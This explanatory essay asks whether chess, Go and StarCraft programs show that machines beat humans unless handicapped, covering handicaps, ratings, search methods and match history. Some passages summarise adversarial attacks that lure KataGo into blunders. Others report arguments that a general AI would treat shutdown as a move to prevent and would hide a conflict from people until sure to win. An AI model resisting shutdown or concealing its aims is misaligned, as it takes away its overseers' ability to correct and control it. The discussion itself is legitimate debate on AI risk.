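# Do chess, Go and StarCraft programs show that machines beat humans unless handicapped?

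## The claim, the games and the kinds of handicap

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo, the strongest Go program, two games to one. The Korea Times reported that he played with two extra stones. Lee Sedol had no extra stones when he lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016.

Matches like these are the basis for the common claim that machines beat humans unless somebody handicaps the machine. Most of the argument concerns chess, Go and StarCraft. In chess and Go, two players take turns on a board that both can see in full. Chess players try to trap the enemy king, and Go players try to surround more territory with stones than their opponent. StarCraft is a video game without turns, in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies all at once and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. *Leveling the Playing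 Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of contests between humans and game programs, cites an estimate that Go has roughly 10^170 possible positions and about 300 possible moves at each turn, while StarCraft has 10^1685 possible states and about 10^50 possible actions at each step.

The programs in these contests are narrow, meaning their makers built or trained them to play one game or a small family of games. A general system, such as a large language model, handles many kinds of task without training for any one game.

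### Three readings of the claim

People who say that machines beat humans unless handicapped may be making any of three claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

On the even-terms reading, which is the most modest, the best program in a given game beats the best human when both sides start from the normal position under the normal rules. Match results can settle this for each game separately, and the answer may differ between chess and StarCraft. Shin accepts it for Go. Before his match he said that beating a program in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

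The every-game reading goes further: programs will overtake people in any game once somebody spends enough effort on it. Recent history gives this some support. The first draft of the paper by Canaan and colleagues recorded a clear human advantage in StarCraft. Before the final version appeared, DeepMind's program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals behind closed doors, though it later lost a live game to one of them. But whenever humans still lead in some game, a defender of the reading can reply that nobody has spent "enough effort" yet, so the human lead hardly counts against it. A version that specified the amount of money or number of years in advance would be easier to test.

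On the forecast reading, games are a preview of how people will fare against more general systems, in matters that may not be games. Match results alone can't establish that. It also requires a reason to think that whatever made the narrow programs strong will carry over. Canaan and colleagues doubt that it does, and deny that anyone can infer human-level intelligence from success in a single game. They draw on the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who observed that people infer competence from performance. We would expect the best human Go player to cope with a board of a different size, or to play passable chess, but most game programs of 2019 could do neither without further training. This objection applies only to the forecast reading, because a program that can only play Go may still win every game of Go it plays.

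### How the programs choose a move

A chess or Go program needs a way to score a position, which programmers call evaluation. For decades people wrote the rules for this by hand. According to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), the leading chess engine of the time, Stockfish, added up values that human experts had assigned to the pieces and their placement, in hundredths of a pawn.

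Evaluation alone can mislead, since a position can look excellent one move before the queen is captured. So the program also runs a tree search. It lays out its possible moves, the possible replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It then evaluates the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. With 300 moves available at each turn, looking three moves ahead already produces 27 million positions, so a program has to skip most of them. Chess engines can drop a candidate move as soon as the search finds one reply good enough to refute it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined this kind of search with special hardware, an evaluation crafted by experts and a stored library of openings and endings.

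Programs took longer to beat the best humans at Go than at chess, partly because Go has more moves to search and partly because nobody could write down a good way to evaluate positions. AlphaGo used neural networks instead. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training gradually changes those numbers until the outputs fit the examples. In AlphaGo's successors, the network takes any position and estimates who will win. It also gives each legal move a probability, which is roughly how promising the move looks at a glance.

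Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, sets out how the search in these later programs uses both outputs. The tree grows by one position at a time. At each fork the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimate over the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position, and c is a constant. Early on n is small, so the second term dominates and the search favors moves with a high P. Each further try of a move raises n and shrinks the second term, so Q matters more. The search then tries a move less often if it looked natural but keeps leading to bad positions. When the allotted number of tries runs out, a program playing at full strength makes the move it tried most often.

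The network trains through self-play, in which copies of the same program play each other. The search picks better moves than the network would pick without it, so the next round of training uses the search's moves and the final results as examples. The improved network then guides a better search. AlphaGo also trained on games by human professionals, but its 2017 successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, did not. According to Joshi, AlphaZero used 44 million training games for chess, at an estimated cost of tens of millions of dollars. A person playing one game an hour without a break would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

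DeepMind described the later programs as starting from nothing. Canaan and colleagues report that the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this, arguing that people had supplied the rules and the entire tree search method. He seems right, but this doesn't affect who wins.

Two features of the method affect games against people. Ordinary self-play rarely produces certain odd positions, including some that the network evaluates badly, because two strong copies of the program seldom reach them. The search also assumes that the opponent will reply as well as the program itself would. This assumption works much less well when the program starts a piece down than when the match is even, so engine makers correct for it with a setting called contempt, which assumes that the opponent will make mistakes.

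StarCraft has 10^50 possible actions per step, too many for this kind of brute-force search. DeepMind trained AlphaStar by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and training strengthens the choices that led to success.

### Ratings and clocks

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number that has meaning only through differences. If one player has a rating d points higher than another, the expected score per game is

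E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Take a gap of 200 points. Then 10^(−200/400) is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, about 0.76. The stronger player should collect around 76 points from 100 games, though the formula does not separate wins from draws. At a gap of 400 points the figure is 91. The international chess federation works from a printed table based on a slightly different curve, and in its rating regulations FIDE (2023) gives the same 76% for a 200-point gap and 92% for a 400-point one.

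A performance rating is the rating that would have predicted a player's actual score against a given set of opponents. In FIDE's table, a 75% score corresponds to a rating lead of 193 points, so someone who scores 7½ out of 10 against opponents averaging 2500 has a performance rating of 2693.

The method cannot measure the rating gap between a person and a program if one side wins every game, because no finite gap fits that result. FIDE calls the difference "necessarily indeterminate" in that case and enters 800 by convention. If a program beats a champion in ten games out of ten, its lead is large, but the score doesn't show whether that lead is 800 points or 1,500. Subtracting the champion's rating from the engine's doesn't solve the problem, because ratings compare players within one pool, and engines get theirs mostly by playing other engines.

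Results also depend on the time control, the thinking time the rules allow. Classical games last hours, rapid games tens of minutes, and blitz games a few minutes. FIDE requires at least 120 minutes for each player, counted over 60 moves, in a rated classical game if either player is rated 2400 or more. Websites use the same terms more loosely. On Lichess, a free chess site, blitz means three to eight minutes a side and anything beyond fifteen counts as classical, so an online "classical" game may be much faster than the word suggests. Short games should favour the program, since a person with three minutes misses things they would find in two hours.

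### Head starts, machine limits and simplified games

A head start gives the human an advantage at the start of the game. At knight odds in chess, for example, the stronger side starts without one of its knights. In Go, the weaker side puts two or more handicap stones on the board before the stronger side moves. In either game, the human can also have more time.

Head starts can measure how large a program's lead is even when it wins every game on even terms. The organisers can take away a pawn, then a knight, then a rook, until the human begins to score. The size of the lead is given by the break-even rating, which is the human rating at which a given head start makes the match even. Head starts cannot explain the lead, because they offset all of the program's advantages at once. A program that wins without its knight may calculate further than its opponent, judge positions better, or simply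 not get tired in the fourth hour.

A machine limit instead restricts the program, by capping its speed, its view of the game or the depth of its search. AlphaStar is the standard example. In its closed-door games it could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from every player, but for the live game its developers made it move a camera around as a human must. Such limits are meant to isolate which ability produced the wins. If a program keeps winning with its speed capped at a human level, superhuman speed was not the whole explanation, but if it starts losing, speed is the most likely one.

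So a head start and a machine limit test different things, and a result under one can't stand in for a result under the other. The July match combined them. Shin received two stones, and according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and could not compute while he was thinking.

It is harder to say which limits make a contest fair. Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which a human and a program can differ. Two concern the interface: what each side perceives, and what actions it can take and how fast. The others are practice, stored knowledge of the game, computing power, exposure to fear and fatigue, and everyday common sense (a human who has never played a game still guesses that coins are good and dragons are bad). The interface hardly matters in chess and Go. A person entered the moves for AlphaGo and placed its stones on the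 board, and using a robot arm instead would not have improved its play. In StarCraft the interface may decide the game, which is why limits on the machine are mostly found in video games, while head starts are mostly found in board games.

The same review points out an awkward double standard with the remaining five. People count deep calculation and steady nerves as skill in a human but see them as unfair advantages in a machine. The review argues that removing every such difference would leave an opponent that is essentially a flesh-and-blood human, with no machine left to test. Limiting the machine makes sense when it helps answer a specific question, such as whether speed alone won the game, but as a general way to make matches fair, it has no clear stopping point.

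Developers have also helped programs by simplifying the game itself. When OpenAI built a program for Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, early matches limited the choice of characters and left out a powerful monster whose death often decides normal games. Each player also had an invulnerable courier for carrying items, while the normal rules gave each team a single courier that opponents could kill. OpenAI later dropped most of these changes but kept the short list of characters. How much a win under such rules shows about skill at the full game depends on what was changed. Canaan and colleagues borrow a test from people who plan football matches between robots and humans. Under this test, the rules should preserve enough of the game that, if the robots won, most spectators would agree that they had won at football.

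### Engines weakened for casual play

Most people who play chess against a computer play a weakened engine, since the full one would be no fun. The usual method is a machine limit, a cap on how many moves ahead the engine may search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether this makes an engine play like a weaker human. They took Lichess games between players rated 1100 to 1900, split them into nine rating bands of roughly half a million positions each, and counted how often an engine chose the move the human had played.

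Fifteen versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15, matched the human move between 33% and 41% of the time. Every version, even the shallowest, matched strong players more often than weak ones. The deepest version matched human moves most often, so the Stockfish that best predicted a fairly weak player's moves played far better than that player. Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, matched 46% at best. Stopping its training early made it weaker but didn't make it resemble human players of any particular level. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

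The researchers then trained a similar network on human games instead of self-play, using 12 million games for each rating band, and had it choose moves without tree search. This program, Maia, matched up to about 52% of human moves, and each version best predicted the moves of players close to the level it had trained on. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did. Adding tree search lowered Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

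These engines date from 2020, and later ones may behave differently. The result is still a reason for caution about limits placed on any machine. A capped engine can score like a club player but make very different mistakes, and a human who beats it may have learned to exploit errors that no human opponent would make.

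## Four answers to the question

Nearly everyone who argues about these matches accepts the scores, but they disagree about why the machines won and what the wins imply for other contests. They take roughly four positions, and some writers hold more than one.

### Machines overtake people and stay ahead

Rich Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that DeepMind used for AlphaStar. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods using large amounts of computing power far outperform methods that rely on human knowledge.

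Sutton's explanation starts from the falling price of computing. The computing power available hardly changes during a single research project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, and programs that can use the extra power do better. Researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but each takes time away from the other, and he thinks built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computing power harder to use.

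Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to build a human understanding of the game's structure into their programs, and then a machine that relied on massive, deep search beat Kasparov. Sutton recalls that these researchers "were not good losers". They said brute force might have won this time, but it wasn't a general strategy and wasn't how people played chess.

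The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game. Sutton says this work proved irrelevant or worse once somebody applied search effectively at scale. Go programs also needed self-play to learn to estimate who was winning. Sutton groups search with learning because both turn extra computing power into better play without requiring extra human insight.

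He finds the same pattern outside games. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but lost to statistical methods that used less such knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, researchers dropped hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes and adopted neural networks. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, then progress levelled off, and eventually a breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning.

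If Sutton is right, the forecast reading has better support than match results alone. AlphaZero is a narrow program, but search and learning are general methods, and chess and Go may be two of the places where they succeeded early. But Sutton's essay compares ways of building AI and doesn't predict that machines will beat people at everything.

Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, describes generality as a spectrum in a podcast interview, Byford and Miles's *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (2021). Stockfish plays only chess. AlphaZero's algorithm can learn chess, Go or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). MuZero, a later DeepMind program, can also learn Atari video games to a superhuman standard. Miles suggests thinking of a general system as a narrow one whose domain is physical reality.

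He concedes that perfect generality is impossible, because nothing could succeed in a world where no action had any predictable effect. But the actual universe is regular, and a system only has to cope with this one. He also expects people to want general systems. A company looking for a machine chief executive, for example, would need one that could read all kinds of information and predict human behaviour, and he doubts that anyone could train it without also giving it most other human abilities.

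The consequences of losing also depend on how general the program is. Miles says in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), another podcast interview, that he would be guaranteed to lose to AlphaGo, but only at Go. If it does something he dislikes, he can switch it off or give it a different goal, and AlphaGo can't plan around this because it has no concept of anything beyond the board. For a system that acts in the wider world, an attempt to switch it off is like an opponent's move in Go, something to anticipate and prevent.

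Miles is reluctant to describe how such a system would win, because any strategy he named would probably not be the best one available. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports that Miles compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a chess grandmaster. The amateur can't work out which moves will beat him, but he can be confident that he will lose. Titotal quotes Miles as saying that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". In the interview with Byford, Miles makes a more cautious claim, which he thinks is enough. He says only that nobody can be sure people would control a superintelligent system, and that the stakes are too high to rely on trying.

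Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, suggests ranking games by how rich their strategy is. A commenter applies this idea in the discussion under *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that draws a more reassuring lesson from chess. At tic-tac-toe, even a perfect program can only draw with a careful person. Chess leaves much more room for superior skill, and Go leaves more still. The commenter thinks anyone who continues the series beyond Go will get a different picture than they would from chess alone.

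### The wins hold under the conditions of the test

Complaints about the conditions of play in StarCraft and Dota 2 concern what the program can see and how fast it can act. Canaan and colleagues point out that board games have conditions too, though they are easier to overlook. Kasparov argued that he should have had access to Deep Blue's earlier games before the 1997 match. IBM's team had prepared most thoroughly for the openings it expected from him, although none of the preparation aimed specifically at Kasparov came up in the match. Deep Blue could also look up stored openings and endings, while tournament rules forbid human players to consult notes. The rules also forbid them to try out variations on a spare board, which would be the human equivalent of tree search.

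Letting the human use the same tools as the machine could make the contest more even, but Canaan and colleagues describe an absurd extreme in which the human has the complete program as an aid and the same algorithm picks the moves for both sides. Taking tools away from the machine is also a problem, because a determined critic can describe any ability a program has as "mere calculation", so no program could ever count as having mastered a game. Canaan and colleagues still value the results. They observe that after a program reaches a milestone, researchers often go on to make it less dependent on human expertise, enormous amounts of practice or inhumanly fast reactions. They also note that an advantage that seems unfair in a game, such as taking in more information than a person could, might be what people want from a machine in practical work.

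The results also depend on the choice of opponents. Most opponents try to win by playing well, and they may never reach the positions that a program handles badly. OpenAI's Dota program beat OG, the reigning world champions, in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of its competitive games, but one team beat it ten times in a row. The AI researcher Mike Cook had warned in 2018 that the program might fail in situations it had never met in self-play.

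Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such situations in Go. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help. A professional playing ordinary good moves could lose to KataGo for years without discovering the weakness, so KataGo's record depends partly on what its opponents have tried. This position is consistent with the programs being extremely strong, and Wang and colleagues themselves call KataGo superhuman.

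### The wins show skill, not intelligence

Other critics accept the match results but object to what people infer from them. This argument is older than the strong Go programs. People had long treated chess as a measure of intelligence in both humans and computers, so observers were unsure what to say when Deep Blue won with a conceptually simple method. Canaan and colleagues describe a *Weekly Standard* article that dismissed the machine's play in one game as mere calculation, then called its win in the next brilliant and creative. A few years earlier, the backgammon analyst Kit Woolsey had called TD-Gammon, an IBM program trained by self-play, "smart" because it learned much as people do. He contrasted it with "dumb" chess programs that only calculated faster.

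AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in one of its games against Lee set off the same argument. *The Washington Post* asked experts whether the move was creative. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos thought it was, while others, including Jerry Kaplan, credited clever programming.

The stronger version of this position rests on the question of what else a program can do with what it has learned, rather than on how its moves look. According to Canaan and colleagues, Marcus raises this question about AlphaZero, which he regards as a hybrid of learned behaviour and human knowledge. They give the example of asking a player to lose on purpose. We would expect a Go champion to manage that at once, but the program trained for a different goal.

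The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so we can infer little about its intelligence from a high level of skill until we know how much practice and built-in knowledge that skill took. By that definition, AlphaZero's skill at chess is weaker evidence of intelligence because it took 44 million training games. In a related objection, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the assumption that success at a narrow task is a first step along a continuous path to general intelligence.

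People who hold this position can accept any number of further machine victories, because even if engineers trained a separate champion program for every game, each one could still play only its own. A single program that did well at unfamiliar games would be harder to reconcile with their position. Researchers have built tests of this ability, such as the General Video Game AI Competition, which gives entrants arcade-style games they have not seen before.

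### Enough resources outweigh skill

Even if machines are more intelligent than humans, they wouldn't necessarily win, because a contest also depends on each side's resources. titotal, an amateur chess player, played ten games against full-strength Stockfish without its queen and lost only one.

titotal uses this result against Miles's comparison. If a superior mind can always find a plan that makes up for a shortage of resources, then Stockfish should have found one against a mediocre player. The engine did set traps and win pieces, but it had too little left to exploit them. From this titotal concludes that for any task there is some level of disadvantage that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Calling an opponent "unbeatable" therefore leaves out a price, the size of the head start that would make it beatable.

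In a conflict with an AI, the argument goes, humans might start with something like an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile system early, they would have all the world's armies, while the system would still need people to supply its electricity and run its servers. titotal admits that nobody knows how large an advantage humans would need. By the usual piece values, an extra queen gives a chess player 30% more material. A 30% advantage in numbers would not be nearly enough in a war, since generals have often beaten larger armies. War also involves secrecy, new technology and betrayal, which are absent from chess and favour the more intelligent side.

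The Effective Altruism Forum essay makes a similar case from AlphaZero. It calls the program "godlike" on even terms, and its author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single game. But the essay puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, and estimates that the program would play at around 1500 without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then be 1,000 points ahead. With d = 1,000, the Elo formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−2.5)), or about 0.997, so the grandmaster should score more than 99 points from 100 games. Nobody has played this match, and the estimate treats human and engine ratings as a single scale.

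The essay also argues that superior skill resembles human skill. AlphaZero learned without human games but still arrived at openings that people had played for centuries. It controls the center, protects its king and attacks weak points, as human players do, but more effectively and consistently. It discovered no shortcut to victory, and it lost 24 of its 1,200 games against Stockfish. The author expects the same of more general systems. An AI asked to design a fusion power plant would probably start from known approaches and would still have to run experiments, because physics limits it as much as it limits us. A commenter replied that the situation in Go looks different.

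### Which positions can be true together

The table compares these positions on the three readings of the claim: the best program beats the best human on even terms, programs will overtake people in every game that gets enough effort, and results in games predict how people will fare against general systems.

| Position | Even-terms reading | Every-game reading | Forecast reading |
|---|---|---|---|
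| Machines overtake people and stay ahead | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The wins hold under the conditions of the test | Accepts for the conditions tested | Leaves open | Rejects, as an inference from games |
| The wins show skill, not intelligence | Accepts | Leaves open | Rejects, as an inference from games |
| Enough resources outweigh skill | Accepts | Leaves open | Rejects the idea that humans must lose |

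A person can reject an inference without rejecting its conclusion. Someone could share Marcus's opinion of AlphaZero and still expect general systems to surpass people, for reasons unrelated to board games. And titotal begins by granting the AI a huge advantage in intelligence, so titotal and Miles could agree about how capable future systems will be and disagree only about whether that capability determines the outcome.

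Several other views can also be combined. Sutton may be right that search and learning produce the strongest programs even if Wang and colleagues can find weaknesses in them, since KataGo can beat top professionals at ordinary Go and still lose to someone who knows its weakness. Canaan and colleagues question both the conditions of matches and what narrow skill shows. Miles's view that a spectrum runs from Stockfish to a fully general system is much harder to reconcile with Mitchell's denial that such a continuum exists.

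### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements depend on things people can measure, such as the size of the head start humans need in chess and Go. titotal's argument implies that some head start will always be enough, however strong the engine. That would be less comforting if humans needed a larger head start against each new generation of engines, because they might eventually need a bigger advantage than they could expect to have in a real conflict.

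StarCraft matters most to people who emphasize test conditions. They would lose one of their better examples if a program limited to human speed and a human view of the map still beat the best professionals.

For Go, the dispute is whether the weakness is temporary. If Sutton's lesson extends to flaws of this kind, more search and training should remove them. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack, and that the same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without adjustment.

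The parties also disagree about how widely the winning methods apply. Chess and Go hide nothing from either player and leave no room for bargaining, so games with hidden cards, partners or negotiation are a harder test of Sutton's generalisation. Sutton classifies tree search as a general method that makes use of computing power, whereas Marcus counts it as knowledge that people built into AlphaZero. The forecast depends on how much help of this kind a system still needs on an unfamiliar task.

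No match can settle which side would start with the advantage, like an extra queen in chess, in a conflict outside a game. The optimistic case in titotal's post requires people to notice a hostile system while it still depends on them. One reader replied that detecting deception is also a battle of brains, and that a superintelligent system would not let people discover the conflict until it was sure to win.

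## Results on even terms in chess and Go

Chess and Go provide the best evidence that machines beat humans on even terms, but the most famous victories are weaker evidence than people often assume. It only became clear that computers were better at chess than the best humans about eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. In Go, the machines' superiority became clear little more than a year after Lee's defeat.

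### Chess from 1996 to 2006

In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. He recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) that he got into trouble in one game and escaped by offering a sacrifice that the machine wrongly accepted. In 1996 he needed a full match to beat a single machine.

| Year | Human and program | Score, human first | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
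| 1996 | Kasparov, Deep Blue | 4–2 | Classical games |
| 1997 | Kasparov, Deep Blue | 2½–3½ | Classical games; IBM could alter the program between games |
| 2002 | Kramnik, Deep Fritz | 4–4 | Kramnik practised for months against a copy of the program |
| 2003 | Kasparov, Deep Junior | 3–3 | Classical games |
| 2003 | Kasparov, X3D Fritz | 2–2 | Kasparov wore 3D glasses and spoke his moves aloud |
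| 2005 | Adams, Hydra | ½–5½ | Hydra ran on 64 processors |
| 2006 | Kramnik, Deep Fritz | 2–4 | Kramnik received a copy in advance and could see the program's opening library |

Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a classical game. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to win the match. For the rematch IBM doubled the machine's processing power, which let it examine 200 million positions a second. Kasparov won the first game and resigned the second. After three draws he blundered early in the sixth game and lost the match.

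Kasparov suspected a human had chosen some of the machine's moves in the second game. IBM denied it, turned down another match and dismantled Deep Blue. Later analysis suggested Kasparov could have drawn the position he resigned, which would have made the match score 3–3. Even if the result is accepted, Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a rating lead of just under 60 points, and six games are far too few to establish a lead that small. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), an estimate by a group that studies the history of AI progress, also cautions that the win doesn't imply Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

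Programs began beating top chess players in fast games before they did so at tournament speed. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, by 5–3. It scored 4½–1½ in the six games with fifteen minutes a side or less, but Anand outscored it 1½–½ in the two games at tournament speed.

The next matches between champions and programs were drawn. Kramnik had generous conditions in 2002. If a game went beyond 56 moves, he could adjourn overnight and analyse the position with his own copy of Fritz. Kasparov had no such help against Deep Junior early in 2003. According to the Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?*, he called this the first fair chess match between a man and a machine. In the last game he reached a decent position and offered a draw because he was afraid of blundering.

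The balance shifted toward the programs in 2004 and 2005. Programs beat teams of three strong players by 8½–3½ and 8–4 in two events in Bilbao. Between those events, Hydra played Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, and won five games and drew one. That score corresponds to a rating lead of more than 400 points, though critics said Adams had prepared badly. The former champion Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in the second Bilbao event, on 21 November 2005. No human is known to have beaten a leading engine under normal tournament conditions since then.

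Kramnik, the world champion, drew four of his six games against Deep Fritz a year later and lost the other two. He lost the second game by overlooking a checkmate in one move from an even position. He needed to win the last game to level the match, so he chose a riskier opening than usual, and lost. Deep Fritz therefore won the last major match on even terms by only four points to two. But Kramnik had been able to prepare against a copy of the program and still did not win a game, which left sponsors little reason to pay for another match. The computer scientist Monty Newborn said at the time that the science was done.

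### The gap in chess ratings

A Swedish association has published ratings for chess programs since 1984. AI Impacts found that an engine on this list first passed the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 and the human record was Kasparov's 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a blog post that uses the same list, gives the year as 2005, and either date is consistent with the match results.

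By July 2020 the top chess engine was rated 3558, while the human record was 2882, which Magnus Carlsen had set in 2014. The gap of 676 points gives the human an expected score of 0.02 per game, or two points from 100 games, for example from four draws and 96 losses. Since the engine record passed the human record, it had risen by 656 points and the human record by 31.

These figures are six years old, and engines have probably improved since. They also come from separate rating pools, and an engine can gain points against other engines through improvements that don't affect its results against grandmasters, who would lose to it anyway. A gap of several hundred points seems safe to assume, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 676.

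### Go from 2015 to 2017

Before AlphaGo, Go programs had beaten top professionals only with four or five handicap stones. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 on even terms. Fan was a 2-dan professional on a scale that runs to 9, far below the world's best. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had used computers to solve checkers, compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without experience and expected Lee Sedol to beat it.

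Lee and AlphaGo played in Seoul in March 2016, with two hours each and three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo won the match by taking the first three games. In the fourth, Lee took territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build influence in the centre, then invaded it. Commentators had begun to think his position was lost when he wedged a stone into the centre at move 78. Gu Li, another leading professional, said he hadn't foreseen the move.

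AlphaGo answered badly while still estimating its chance of winning at 70%. Eight moves later the estimate dropped sharply, and the program played a series of very poor moves. It resigned once the estimate fell below 20%. The Go writer David Ormerod suspected that the cause was a known weakness of tree search, which can miss an important line of play that starts with an odd move. Lee found his move at the board, without the help of a program trained to find AlphaGo's mistakes. AlphaGo won the fifth game despite a serious early error.

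Around New Year 2017 a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, played professionals online and won all 60 games. In May it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. Ke lost the first game by half a point, which is weak evidence that the game was close, because AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, not its margin. It would choose a nearly certain win by one point over a likely win by 20.

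DeepMind then played its Go programs against one another. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the exact version that had beaten Lee, under the time controls of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero had trained for three days and ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

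AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee corresponds to a lead of about 240 rating points. On DeepMind's internal scale, the 40-day AlphaGo Zero had 5,185 points and the version that beat Lee had 3,739, a difference of 1,446. Adding the two leads gives a rough estimate that AlphaGo Zero was nearly 1,700 points above Lee. This estimate is unreliable because the 240-point lead is based on five games and the 1,446-point lead on programs playing each other at five seconds a move.

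*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) makes a more careful argument for dating superhuman Go to 2017. AlphaGo Master's three wins over Ke don't prove that it was stronger than he was. But AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89% of their games, so Zero would be the favourite against Ke if Master could beat him more than 11% of the time. This assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to another. KataGo's losses to otherwise weak programs show that it doesn't always, but the 11% threshold leaves a lot of room for error.

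Lee retired in 2019, saying that AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

### Why the lead kept growing

A champion who loses to a human can study the games and win a rematch. Kasparov thought that with better preparation he would have had good chances against Deep Blue in 1998, but that computers were bound to overtake people eventually. Human players have improved, in part by training with engines. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players and argue that AI has enhanced human performance rather than replaced it. But the programs could improve in several ways that people cannot.

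Chess engines improved because computers got faster and programmers found better algorithms. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a blog post, estimates the contribution of each from games between old and new versions of Stockfish with different amounts of thinking time. It attributes 30–50% of the rating gains to hardware and the rest to better algorithms. The test used fast games, so the split may be different in long ones.

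In 2009, the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, for a performance rating of 2898. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

Tree search lets a program play better just by running on faster hardware. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when its network played the move that looked best without searching. Strong humans look ahead too, but their calculation doesn't speed up as hardware improves, and according to Kasparov they depend much more on judging a handful of moves correctly than on looking deeper.

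Self-play removed the need for good human teachers. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, note that the practice games improve along with the program. AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee after 36 hours. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted human experts' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network beat it after less than a day of self-play training. In chess, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero went from random moves to a superhuman level within 24 hours.

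Programs also keep their gains, because developers can copy a strong engine onto any suitable machine and go back to the old version if a new one turns out weaker. When a human champion retires, most of the skill is lost, and the next champion has to learn the game from scratch. Books and engines speed up that learning, but nobody can copy one player's skill into another. To retake the lead, humans would have to improve faster than the programs for years, but ratings since 2006 show the programs improving faster.

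### How long the crossing took

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner to superhuman level. It counts from 1957, when an early program may have had a rating of around 800, to Rybka in 2006. The start date is poorly supported because it comes from a graph whose author gave no sources. For Go, Grace estimates more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017.

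For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) estimates a span of about 21 years, from the game's release in 1998 to AlphaStar's closed-door wins in 2018. Korzekwa labels the end point superhuman in a table, but in the text claims only a broadly high professional level and warns that the comparison depends on how fast the program may give commands. AI Impacts (2020) also uses "high professional level" in a summary. The date is therefore in dispute, and the 2018 wins shouldn't be counted with chess and Go as a case of programs surpassing humans.

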